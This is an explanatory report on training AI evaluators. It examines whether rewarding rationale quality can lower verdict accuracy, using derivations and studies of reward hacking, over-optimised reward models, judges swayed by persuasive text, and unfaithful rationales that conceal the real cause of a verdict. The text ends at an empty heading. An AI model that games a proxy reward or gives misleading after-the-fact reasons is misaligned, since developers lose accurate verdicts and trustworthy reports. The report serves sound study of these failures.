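# When Better-Looking Reasoning Comes with Worse Judgments in Trained Evaluators

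## What does a trained evaluator produce, and how is each part scored?

An evaluator is an AI model that developers train to judge the output of other models. Given a question and one or more candidate answers, most evaluators now write a rationale, which explains the decision or works towards it, and a verdict, which is the decision itself, such as "A is better", "correct", or a score. A verdict is fairly easy to grade because it can be compared with a trusted answer, called the gold label. A rationale has no single right wording, so whoever grades it must first decide what makes a rationale good. Developers can reward either part during training, and rewarding one may improve the other, have no effect on it, or make it worse. The concern is that rewarding a model for better-looking rationales could make its verdicts worse.

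Evaluators are in demand because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, track human opinion poorly on complex or creative tasks, as Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observe in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. Evaluators are used at every stage of a model's development, according to Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *J1*. A laboratory may use one to rank competing models on a benchmark, or to check twenty proofs a model has written of the same theorem and discard those with gaps. It may also use the verdicts as rewards for training another model, which then learns whatever the evaluator approves, even when the evaluator is wrong.

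An evaluator that compares or grades answers is also usually called a "judge" when it is a language model. An evaluator that writes a rationale and whose verdict serves as a reward is called a "generative reward model". Earlier reward models produced only a number.

### How developers train an evaluator

Training needs questions with known verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 of them without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer in each pair did not match the known result. For 17,000 everyday requests, a model wrote a distorted version of each request, and its fluent reply to that version served as the worse answer.

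The training loop then runs as follows, in the widely used method that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, also adopt. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several judgments of the same pair. A rule gives each judgment a reward. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

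Suppose four judgments earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm makes the text of judgments with positive advantages more likely and that of the others less likely. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, normally the model before training.

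The simplest rule is a verdict-only reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. (Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which gives the reward only if the model picks the better answer in both orders of presentation.) If all four verdicts in a group are right, each gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, even if one rationale is careful and another is nonsense. The rule still shapes rationales in groups with both right and wrong verdicts, because the update covers the whole judgment. Any wording that tends to precede right verdicts becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to them.

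A rationale reward depends on the quality of the rationale, usually as graded by a meta-judge, a model that assesses an evaluator's judgments rather than the original answers. Developers can combine this reward with one for a correct verdict. Wang and colleagues multiply the two into a gated reward, so a good rationale gets no reward if the verdict is wrong. Others train on pairs of better and worse judgments instead of using group scoring, as *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does.

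### Scoring the verdict

Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. If eight of ten answers are right and an evaluator accepts all ten, its accuracy is 80%, though it has caught no errors. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the evaluator's accuracy on right answers with its accuracy on wrong ones. Here those are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the expected score for random guessing.

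The choice of measure can change which evaluator looks better. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. One judge caught 47 of the 83 and correctly cleared 848 of the other 917, for an accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The other caught 63 and cleared 784, for scores of 0.85 and 0.81, so selecting on plain accuracy would favor the judge that missed more violations.

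Balanced accuracy can also hide a change in how readily models accept answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with a plausible explanation. With a plain explanation, the models rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. The effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and balanced accuracy, calculated from those averages, fell by about one. On average, the models accepted more answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only the separate rejection rates for right and wrong answers show this, so a study of evaluators should report both.

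Class imbalance matters less when the evaluator compares two answers, and Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy there. But the evaluator's choice can depend on the order of the answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this by reversing 1,120 pairs of answers. A consistent evaluator would choose the same answer in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to do so in 25% of cases, Qwen3-4B in 44% and Llama 3 8B in 76%. These models are small and not recent.

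Accuracy under both orders counts a pair as correct only if the evaluator picks the better answer whichever answer is shown first. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing in both orders as standard practice. Suppose an evaluator judges ten pairs and gets seven right in each order, but only five right in both. Its accuracy is 70% in either order and 50% under both, which is still better than the 25% expected from independent coin flips. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen3-8B, before any training as a judge, scored 65.2% in one order and 53.6% under both. When one paper reports lower "accuracy" than another, the difference may therefore come only from the measure used.

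### Four things people mean by good reasoning

Rationale quality is a grader's score for the rationale. The score means little unless we know what the grader looked at, because at least four different properties are called good reasoning.

One is that the rationale persuades its readers, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A rationale can persuade even when its conclusion is wrong. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. Arguments that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by nearly half a point. Arguments for the right answers lowered their ratings, perhaps because defending the obvious makes it sound doubtful. Length and detail can also persuade. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of models that judge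 recorded speech, warns that detailed diagnostic language can make a mistaken judgment look credible. Legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check the text, differs from plausibility because a clear rationale may persuade readers or make its mistakes easier to spot.

A rationale may instead be scored by how well it matches an expert's reasons. Wang and colleagues split each expert's explanation into separate points, have a model match them one to one with the evaluator's points, and report the share recovered. In their example, a user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the expert read as characters. The expert preferred answer B and listed four points, among them that answer A never named the product and ran over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini and the larger o3 also chose B, so their verdict accuracy on this example is the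 same. But o3 recovered three of the expert's points, while o3-mini praised the emoji and the layout and recovered none. Comparing an evaluator with a single expert can penalize valid reasoning, because people explain the same decision in different ways, especially on ambiguous tasks. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make this point about explanations generally in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

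The third property is that the claims are true and support the verdict. Sun and colleagues divide this into soundness (the evidence is accurate and the inferences hold), coverage (the rationale addresses the issues that matter) and decision support (the verdict follows from what the rationale establishes). Each is scored from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the cube root of their product, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. This method doesn't need a reference explanation, but it relies on models to do the checking. Coverage scores deserve particular caution because, on 500 human-annotated examples, the model that lists the important issues found only about 29% of those the annotators had listed.

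The last measure is faithfulness, which is whether the rationale reflects what actually produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, use the term "rationalization bias" for judges that systematically give persuasive reasons that did not cause the decision. Reading the rationale cannot show whether it is faithful, so researchers change an irrelevant detail and check whether the verdict shifts and whether the rationale mentions the detail. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented dates to pairs of answers, marking one "new" and the other "old", and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled "new", and its reasons never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on creative writing, also without mentioning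 the date. Two of the six models often cited the label on factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but almost never on creative writing. All six models are now old, so the rates may not carry over to current systems, though the method still applies.

These properties don't always occur together. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked groups of 25 people to judge an AI model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards to defend each answer. Those explanations could not be a record of how the first model reached its answers, yet participants rated them helpful for understanding how it did so in 83% of cases, against 56.5% for the first model's own reasoning text. The group also accepted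 more right answers than people who saw no explanation (74% against 60%) and slightly more wrong ones (58% against 54%), though the second difference is too small to rely on.

An evaluator can also give a faithful explanation that is a poor reason, as when it writes "I chose A because it is longer" and length was why it chose A. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor gold labels can measure faithfulness, because both measure what people expect good reasoning to look like.

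### One question, four judgments

Sun and colleagues illustrate the distinctions with a question about how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A divides by 300 million metres per second, gets about 23,833 seconds, and correctly converts that to 6.62 hours. Answer B tries to convert the speed of light to metres per hour, but divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying, and ends at "about 5 minutes". Its figures are also inconsistent, because the speed it states, 83.3 billion metres per hour, would give about 86 hours, not the 0.0859 hours it reports.

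The gold label is A. The first two judgments below paraphrase real output from the model Qwen3-8B. The two with the wrong verdict are invented for illustration.

| Rationale | Verdict | The judgment | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Right | B converts the speed of light wrongly and gets a time far too short; A's calculation is correct. A is better. | Sun and colleagues |
| Bad | Right | B's "about 5 minutes" is factually correct, but A uses the standard rounded speed of light and keeps to hours. A is better. | Sun and colleagues |
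| Good | Wrong | B converts the speed of light wrongly and gets a time far too short; A's calculation is correct. B is better. | Invented |
| Bad | Wrong | B starts from the exact speed of light, so its 5 minutes is the precise figure; A's rounding throws its answer off by hours. B is better. | Invented |

A verdict-only reward gives the first two judgments the same score. Their rationales, however, score 0.944 and 0.232 respectively for soundness, and 1.000 and 0.500 for coverage. Both get 1.000 for decision support because each one's stated conclusions favour A, and the overall scores are 0.981 and 0.488. The second judgment is an example of what researchers call spurious correctness, a right verdict with the wrong reasons. It is also incoherent, because A's figure of 6.62 hours would be wrong if light took five minutes.

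The third judgment's claims are true and an expert would recognise them, but they support A. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, flipping the verdict leaves soundness and coverage unchanged but lowers decision support from 1 to 0, which also lowers the overall score. A meta-judge that checked only whether the claims were true would still score the judgment highly.

The fourth rationale is the most worrying because it is false but fluent, mentions a real difference between the answers (B does start from the exact value), and reaches a verdict that follows from its claims. A grader who judged it by how convincing it sounded might well move it into the "good" rows, and a rationale reward built on that grader would then reinforce a wrong verdict.

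A reader cannot confirm that any of the four judgments is faithful just by reading it. The model that wrote the first judgment may have found the conversion error, or it may have favoured whichever answer came first and then given a true reason. Sun and colleagues say that their scores do not establish faithfulness.

### Three training outcomes

An experiment that trains an evaluator can report changes in rationale quality and verdict accuracy, each of which needs a baseline. Some studies compare the trained model with the same model before training, and others compare it with a copy trained on the same data but rewarded only for its verdicts. A model trained with a rationale reward could be more accurate than it was before training but less accurate than the verdict-only copy.

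Three outcomes matter once the baseline is fixed. In "rationale up, verdict down", explanations score better while decisions become less accurate. This is the harm this report examines, and direct evidence for it is limited and mixed. "Verdict up, rationale down" is better documented. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that agreement with experts' reasons declined when training rewarded only the verdict. In "both up", explanations and decisions improve together, as Sun and colleagues report for training that takes account of both.

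## Why could rewarding explanations make verdicts less accurate?

Suppose a developer rewards an evaluator only for the quality of its rationales. Training then makes judgments with high-scoring rationales more common, along with the verdicts they contain. Accuracy rises if high-scoring rationales tend to come with correct verdicts, and falls if they tend to come with wrong ones. A short calculation makes this precise and shows why a check before training can mislead.

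### The covariance condition

Take a single question. Before training, the model writes each possible judgment of it with some probability p. The grader gives that judgment a quality score Q, and A is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Now let training reweight the judgments in proportion to exp(bQ), where b is the strength of optimisation:

new probability = p × exp(bQ) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At b = 0 the model is unchanged. At b = 5, if one judgment scores 0.2 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was at b = 0.

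The exponential comes from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers normally measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each output's probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if the objective is the mean score minus β times this divergence, the best model is the starting model reweighted by exp(score ÷ β). So b is 1/β, and a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other model does as well on this objective.

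Expected accuracy is the sum of each new probability times A. When we differentiate with respect to b, the exponential contributes a factor of Q and Z subtracts the average of Q, which leaves

rate of change of accuracy = mean(Q × A) − mean(Q) × mean(A) = Cov(Q, A)

where all the means are under the current model, not the starting one. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states the same identity for any proxy score and any true reward. Accuracy falls exactly when the covariance is negative. Since A is only ever 0 or 1, this happens exactly when wrong judgments outscore right ones on average.

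Replacing A with Q shows that mean quality rises at a rate equal to the variance of Q, which is never negative. Quality therefore rises whether accuracy is rising or falling, so a developer cannot use a rising quality curve to judge whether the verdicts are becoming more accurate.

### A worked example

A hypothetical evaluator writes three kinds of judgment. 50% are specific and right, with a quality score of 0.6. Another 20% are fluent but wrong, and score 0.9. The remaining 30% are vague and wrong, and score 0.1. Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right, so it starts at 0.50.

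| Strength b | Specific and right (accuracy) | Fluent and wrong | Vague and wrong | Mean quality | Cov(Q, A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.51 | +0.045 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.59 | +0.006 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.66 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.064 |

At first, training mostly reduces the share of vague judgments, which are all wrong, so accuracy improves. Once few of those are left, training mainly replaces right judgments (quality 0.6) with fluent wrong ones (quality 0.9). Accuracy starts to fall at b ≈ 1.15, where mean quality passes 0.6. It drops below its starting value at about b = 2.4 and tends to zero as b grows.

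Before training, the correlation between rationale quality and verdict accuracy is +0.31. A developer who checked it would correctly find that better rationales go with better verdicts, but this finding holds only for the starting model.

Over the whole of training, a version of the identity also holds: the total change in accuracy equals the covariance, under the starting model, between A and the factor by which training multiplies each judgment's probability. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves this result for rewards in general. At b = 5 the factor is 3.15 for fluent wrong judgments, 0.70 for right ones and 0.06 for vague ones. Under heavy optimisation, then, the correlation across all judgments matters less than whether the highest-scoring judgments are right.

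*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward can change as optimisation strengthens: it can improve steadily, improve then decline, decline then improve, or decline throughout. An early rise or fall is therefore not a reliable guide to the result at the end of training.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised reward models

Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models. Human labels cost too much for the experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimised answers against the smaller models, using either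 reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

The large model's score rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed

score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty above). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the decline.

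Random error in the proxy need not cause a decline. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, true quality still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better because they were better in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that heavy optimisation can become useless or harmful when very large errors in the proxy are more common than very large differences in true quality. By that reasoning, a grader that occasionally gives top marks to nonsensical rationales is more dangerous than one that is slightly inconsistent on all of them.

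Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that quality still rises and then falls as n grows in best-of-n sampling, but that it kept improving when unusual answers were marked down.

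A score that correlates with true reward before training can become a poor guide to it once a policy is trained to maximise that score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward under a starting policy, and reward hacking as optimisation that leaves true reward lower than that policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive as people do. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited. In the language-model experiment, true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and rose to 16.81 with a well-chosen KL penalty, which limits that drift.

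Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a lower bound on the true gain:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

Here r is the starting correlation, both gains are in standard deviations under the starting model, and χ² is the mean squared reweighting factor minus one, which measures how far the model has moved. In the worked example at b = 5, accuracy falls by 0.30 standard deviations, or 15 points, which is the largest loss the bound allows. The example is therefore a worst case for a correlation of 0.31. Most proxies with that correlation would do less damage after the same reweighting, but the correlation alone isn't enough to rule out a loss this large.

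More training data improves the grader slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model and found that the KL divergence a proxy can usefully support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that rule, ten times as much data adds about 2.3 units of divergence, whether the developer starts with a thousand comparisons or a million.

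These results all concern the quality of answers or actions, so they apply to rationales and verdicts only by analogy. A developer training an evaluator is often in a better position than the analogy implies, because Laidlaw and colleagues assume that nobody can observe the true reward, whereas the developer often has gold labels and can track accuracy during training.

### Where the calculation is idealised

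The formula describes the best model for a given penalty, but real training may stop well short of that model or take another path. A developer also can't infer b from the KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They also ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

Reweighting also changes only how often the model writes judgments it could already write. Real training adjusts parameters that all questions share, so a reward on one question also changes judgments on others. This could make verdicts more accurate. For example, an evaluator that learns to redo the arithmetic because graders like to see it may start catching errors it used to miss, which a covariance measured on its old judgments would not predict. Training can also make verdicts less accurate if the model learns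 a confident style on easy questions and carries it over to hard ones.

Because the model can't choose its questions, the effect of rewarding explanation quality depends on the covariance between quality and accuracy within each question, averaged over questions. Pooling judgments from different questions can give a misleading answer. Suppose half the questions are easy, and every judgment of them is right and has an explanation that scores 0.8 for quality. On the hard half, right and wrong judgments are equally common, but explanations for the right ones score 0.3 and those for the wrong ones score 0.4. The covariance across all the judgments is about +0.04, but the average within questions is about −0.01, so training on quality would lower accuracy.

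### No tie between the verdict and the text

Four mechanisms could make an evaluator's rationale score and its accuracy diverge, and each would produce different evidence. In the simplest case, the reward does not depend on the verdict. A grader who reads only the rationale gives it the same score whether the evaluator then picks A or B.

In the idealised calculation, this does limited damage because Q depends only on the text, so reweighting doesn't change the probability of each verdict given each text. In real training, those probabilities can change, because nothing in the reward discourages a verdict that contradicts its own rationale. Verdicts can therefore drift as the parameters change, and random drift makes an evaluator that began above chance less accurate.

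Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested an extreme case, though their model answered legal questions instead of judging answers. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for answering correctly or even for giving an answer. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 50.0%, which is chance, to 7.2%.

Nearly all of that fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a readable "yes" or "no" dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in the limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), so responses grew until the limit cut off the answer line at the end. Of the 35 or so remaining answers, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 answers are too few to show that the model's legal judgment was preserved, let alone improved. The experiment shows that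 training can make a model stop giving readable verdicts when the reward doesn't depend on them, but not that it makes the model reach worse ones.

A sign of this problem is a growing share of verdicts that are missing or don't follow from the rationale. A developer could also give the trained model rationales that the original model wrote and see whether it draws different conclusions from them than the original did. A gated reward, like the one Wang and colleagues use, prevents this problem.

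### Wrong judgments can have the rewarded features

In the worked example, the grader rewards fluency, detail or confidence, and some wrong judgments have plenty of all three. Palta and colleagues found that such text can sway people, and it can sway models too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and all 14 of the AI judges it tested often gave them inflated scores. GPT-4o was the least affected, but it still scored solutions up to 4.2% higher. Those judges were grading solutions, but a meta-judge that grades rationales is the same kind of model and does much the same kind of reading.

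How soon the harm appears depends on how often the starting model writes wrong judgments that outscore the right ones. If fluent wrong judgments were 2% of the judgments in the example instead of 20%, and vague ones replaced the rest, accuracy would rise to about 0.80 at b ≈ 4.6 and then fall. Making these errors rarer delays the fall but doesn't prevent it, and a developer who stopped before it began would see only the benefit.

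Here the verdicts follow from their rationales, so checking for contradictions would reveal no problem. But the rationales contain false claims, and the share of correct verdicts among the top-scoring judgments shrinks as training continues. Scores from a second grader that checks facts should also stop rising while the first grader's scores continue to rise.

### Some verdicts are easier to argue for

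A reviewer who names a faulty line and a failing input looks more diligent than one who writes "I checked this and found no problem," though both may have worked equally hard. If a grader gives extra credit to rejections for this reason, the covariance condition implies that accuracy falls exactly when the evaluator's rejections are right less often than its acceptances.

The closest evidence comes from prompting rather than training. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the second prompt raised the rejection rate for programs labelled correct from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered the acceptance rate for buggy ones from 11.5% to 7.9%.

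*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports a replication with six newer models that found a much smaller effect. It also found that the released code never ran one benchmark's tests and that some programs labeled correct were defective. After an audit of the labels, the richer prompt raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%. Further checks found more defects in the rejected programs, and with those labels corrected, the rise was from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some of the apparent false rejections were therefore correct, but the gold labels had counted them as errors. The false acceptance rate barely changed, at 1.0% and 0.8%.

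Approval is sometimes the easier verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics invented objections to only 0.8–1.7% of correct answers on a science benchmark and 3.0–10.7% on programming problems, and missing a real flaw was the more common mistake. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model, fine-tuned to critique its own answers, that called 4% of them wrong when 29% were. Adding a reward for critiques that matched the truth raised the share it called wrong to 21%. A rationale reward that favoured fault-finding might well have improved that model.

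This mechanism would raise the rejection rates for both right and wrong answers. Its effect on overall accuracy would depend on the mix of answers in the test, so training could make an evaluator less accurate on a set of mostly correct programs and more accurate on a set of mostly buggy ones. Evaluators that compare two answers would have to be biased in a different way, perhaps towards the answer whose flaws are harder to describe.

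### The verdict comes before the text

A model may also reach its verdict first and then write a rationale to fit. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in five small models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer before any reasoning had appeared. On questions about anachronisms and social norms, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On sports questions they mostly scored above 0.9. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning also helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on those questions rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it reasoned first.

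Pushing the activations towards the opposite answer often changed the outcome, and the models then invented false premises or drew conclusions that their premises didn't support. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did the same with decisions to call a software tool, flipping between 7% and 79% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning often justified the new decision. By July, *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) took it as established that models encode answers before they reason.

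That seems too strong as a general rule. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a model trained to reason before deciding whether to intervene with one trained to decide directly. The direct model's decision could be read almost perfectly in advance (0.997 on the same scale). The reasoning model's decision scored 0.664, barely above the 0.631 achievable from the wording of the input alone, and became readable only near the end of the reasoning. Among evaluators, Tapwal and colleagues found that judges often rationalised when the labels attached to summaries changed, but the study tested only summarisation and reported no confidence intervals.

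If a model's verdict on a question is fixed before it writes a rationale, every rationale it writes for that question comes with the same verdict, so the covariance for that question is zero. Rewarding the rationale would then produce better justifications of the same decisions. Accuracy would stay flat as rationale quality rose, so this would not explain a fall in accuracy. Deleting the rationale would also leave the verdicts unchanged.

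Asking for an explanation can still affect a verdict that comes before it. Jin and Chen's longer prompt asked for the yes or no first, so the written explanation came too late to produce the verdict, yet the request for an explanation and a fix changed the verdicts. Training could shift an early decision in a similar way. But a reward on the text affects the verdict most directly when the model works out its answer as it writes, as Cox and colleagues' models seem to do on logical deduction. On those tasks, a rationale reward can do the most good or the most harm, depending on how well it is designed.

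## Does good reasoning go with accurate verdicts before training rewards it?

If an evaluator becomes less accurate when its reasoning is switched off, it was working out at least some of its verdicts as it wrote. But this test doesn't give the sign of the covariance between how good the reasoning looks and whether the verdict is right, because an evaluator could gain a great deal from reasoning and still write its most impressive rationales when it is wrong. The sign depends on whether, among the judgments an evaluator might write of the same question, the better-looking ones reach the right verdict more often.

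### Evaluators with and without reasoning

Reasoning first generally makes verdicts more accurate, mainly on questions where there is something to check. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small models from the Qwen3 family, which can either answer directly or "think", meaning that they write a long chain of reasoning first. The questions came from RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known preferences, and the models saw each pair in both orders. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, gained about 10 points on average:

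| Type of question | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Right only with thinking | Right only without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 16.6% | 1.7% |

Thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as judging without it. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took more than eight times as much and gained only 4.5 points. Thinking also made the verdicts harder to sway. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, the model kept its verdict 92% of the time with thinking and 87% without.

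Thinking did little for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) on hard chat and safety questions, where its accuracy stayed below 50%. The 4-billion-parameter model judged safety questions more accurately with a written checklist of what a good response contains (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%). Safety verdicts depend on someone else's policy, which a model can't work out by reasoning harder.

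The table also includes pairs that the model got right only without thinking. Some of these are probably random variation between runs, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found signs that reasoning can make judgments worse. On their test data, reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the one with 4 billion, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the one with 8 billion. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little, and on some of them it fell.

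The researchers then trained a small network to predict which pairs were worth the extra reasoning. With two related 8-billion-parameter models, one of which reasons at length, reasoning about every pair gave 79.9% accuracy and used 4.1 times as much compute as not reasoning. Reasoning about only the selected pairs gave 80.9% accuracy and used 2.9 times as much. This higher accuracy would be very unlikely if reasoning never turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The Qwen3 models could not make this selection themselves. When asked whether they needed to reason about a pair, they output "yes" more than 99% of the time.

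Two of the study's examples show how reasoning can help or hurt. In one, the judge compared two solutions to a problem about how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without long reasoning, it preferred the more detailed solution, which had miscounted the contribution of 49. With long reasoning, it did the sum (7 + 1 = 8), found the mistake and chose the other solution. The second example was a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The judge chose correctly without long reasoning. With long reasoning, it settled on a different answer option and picked the worse response, criticising the better one for not choosing that option in a rationale that was longer and more specific than its original one.

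In that study, the judges that did not reason at length still wrote a short explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared judging with a short explanation to judging with none, and found that removing the explanation often helped. Four models scored answers from 1 to 9. Developers usually take the model's most likely score, but the model assigns a probability to every score, and an average weighted by those probabilities can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1.

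With these averages, judges that wrote no explanation were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one answer at a time, got 72.7% of RewardBench pairs right with an explanation and 79.3% without. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the harm to the model committing to one line of argument, after which nearly all the probability falls on one score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spread of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When the researchers used only the most likely score, removing the explanation gained 1.4 points on average instead of 6.5, so much of the harm came from losing information about how sure the judge was.

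The result did not hold for small models that chose directly between two answers. One of them, Prometheus 2 7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on a second benchmark when it wrote no explanation. All four models date from before long reasoning became common, which may be why this study's results differ from those of the Qwen3 studies.

Results on consistency are also mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced the Sage benchmark, which measures how often a judge's preference changes when two answers swap places. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made its preferences slightly more stable. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair helped more, cutting inconsistency by 16%. Debate between several copies of the same model mostly reduced consistency. Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 13% of easy pairs when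 it judged alone and on 33% after a debate, although a larger Qwen3 model became more consistent on hard pairs. Of two JudgeLRM models, which were trained to reason about their verdicts, the larger was 21% less inconsistent than its base model, and the smaller was 10% more inconsistent than its own.

These consistency results are weaker evidence about accuracy than the RewardBench figures, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Still, among the 13 models in the main test, the less consistent ones tended to make more errors.

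Strong general reasoning may not be enough for accurate verdicts when a model can't check its answer by redoing a calculation or running a program. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's score is hard to distinguish from chance.

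### Do better rationales go with better forecasts?

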